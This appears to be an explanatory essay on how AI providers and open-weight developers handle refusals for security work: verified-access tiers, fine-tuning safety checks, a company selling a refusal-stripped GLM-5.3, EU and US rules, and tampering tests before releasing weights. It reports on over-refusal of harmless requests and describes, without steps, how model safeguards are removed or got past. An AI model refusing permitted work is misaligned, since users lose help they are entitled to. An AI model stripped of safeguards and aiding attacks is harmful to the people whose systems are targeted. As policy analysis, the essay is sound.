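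Applicants have to prove who they are and what they do. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar evidence, such as public credit for finding a recent flaw. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. An honest firm that opened last month and has no public record would probably have to wait.

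The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that, besides honesty, the company considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Verified users remain under supervision. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and has people review automated warnings. OpenAI lowers refusals only after an approved customer turns the setting on, and forbids customers to share their access. It also encourages customers to use a mode in which a separate check examines an AI agent's riskier actions before it takes them. This guards against harm from the model as well as the user, since a model with fewer restrictions could do damage even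 while working for an honest tester.

### Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

In January 2024, Stanford HAI, a research institute, observed that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or planned to. It called offering fine-tuning fundamentally at odds with the safeguards in the original models.

OpenAI and Microsoft both test the trained model before a customer can use it. OpenAI checks it in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, instructions for illegal acts and encouragement of self-harm. Each category has its own limit on failed examples. If a model exceeds any limit, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. An auditing agent like the one Egler and colleagues built could look for harm that a fixed test misses.

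All 13 of OpenAI's categories concern harmful output, so a model that refused everything could presumably pass. OpenAI advises customers to test for themselves whether a model suits their purpose, and a developer repairing over-refusal would have to measure it through such tests.

That developer has little time left to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI's guide lists only three models for supervised fine-tuning, all versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so even customers who still have access cannot use it to repair a current model.

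OpenAI is thus ending a service that let customers change refusals while expanding one in which it makes the changes itself. Security testers benefit, but the developer of the shopping assistant doesn't, because selling soft drinks isn't authorised security work and Daybreak's rules exclude applications that serve the public.

### Anyone who edits an open-weight model

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), a Chinese company, released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic researchers found that it could build complete software attacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives some of their figures. In one test, on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.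 Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

On 31 August, Abliteration, a Palo Alto company, began selling a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company used orthogonalization, its name for removing the part of the model responsible for refusals. The company says the model's other abilities are unchanged. It advertises the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, tasks it says other models refuse.

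An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm and can't produce images or video. So even a company that promises AI that "doesn't say no" considers some refusals warranted. Wright doesn't report how the company enforces these limits or whether it checks who its customers are.

### Who should decide

Security testers have good reason to complain about refusals. Wright describes complaints from Fable 5 customers that it blocked harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, and thinks Abliteration is targeting developers annoyed by such refusals. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His company has verified access to Anthropic's models, so his complaint is also an argument for verified-access programmes.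 These programmes don't help testers who fail the checks or can't let a provider keep confidential data.

People who favour open models argue that whoever runs a model should control it. Vonk often argues this because nobody can take away a model on your own machine, raise its price or quietly change it. Anthropic, by contrast, suspended its customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after their launch. Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written by Z.ai, add that defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and keep sensitive data on their premises. But Vonk acknowledges that nobody can take away or change an attacker's copy either, and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

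Wright calls it reckless to answer excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicts a grey market in models stripped of their safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous abilities without any regulation. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), from the German technology outlet heise online, notes that the company's product helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

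How much Abliteration adds to the danger depends on the attacker. A skilled attacker could already get past GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to edit a model themselves, because they can use one that a more skilled team has edited and shared. For the largest open models, they expect misuse risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A company that sells access to an edited model lowers that barrier, because its customers don't have to edit or host the model themselves.

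OpenAI also sells a model trained to help with attacks that its general model refuses, so the critics' case against Abliteration can't rest on the lowered refusals alone. Their argument is stronger when it is about who can buy the model and whether anyone monitors how they use it. A company selling access to an edited open model could check its customers' identity and monitor their use, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If it gave them the weights, it would lose that control.

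### What the law asks of people who modify models

As of September 2026, US federal policy did not require developers to build any particular safeguards into their models, according to Wright. The Trump administration had introduced a framework that let the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release, but the framework exempted open-source models. Someone who removed refusals from an open-weight model therefore broke no federal rule about safeguards, though using the model to break into someone else's computer would still be a crime.

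The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). The shopping assistant's repair would hardly qualify. Removing all refusals from a model like GLM-5.3 might, because it makes dangerous help much easier to get even if the model's abilities stay the same.

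Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. If a company like Abliteration counted as such a provider, it would have to examine what it sells, but these duties don't ban removing refusals. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

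### What to test before releasing weights

Nobody can recall the weights of an open model, so most advice to developers concerns what to do before release. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make from it. Testers need full access to the model and should try the whole range of tampering, including compressing the model or merging it with another. Casper and colleagues likewise consider tampering tests necessary for judging the real risks.

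Developers should then measure the safety gap, which is the difference in a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. This gap tends to widen as models grow, because a large model can give much more dangerous help than a small one once its refusals are removed.

Developers need to compare the results with what people can already get. If existing tools and models offer the same dangerous help cheaply, releasing another model adds little risk. Tse and colleagues warn, however, that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to repeat the tests after any important change to a model's training, the tools it can use or the release plan.

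Tse and colleagues recommend fully releasing a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the model and for the modified versions people might make, including uncensored ones. They suggest releasing riskier models gradually or only to vetted researchers, and withholding the most dangerous ones until a new evaluation. Filtering pretraining data can reduce the danger in advance.

They present GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Fasano and colleagues say Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a gradual release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't limit what people do with the weights once they are public. By the framework's standard, Z.ai should have published GLM-5.3's weights only if it was prepared to see a version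 like Abliteration's in general use.
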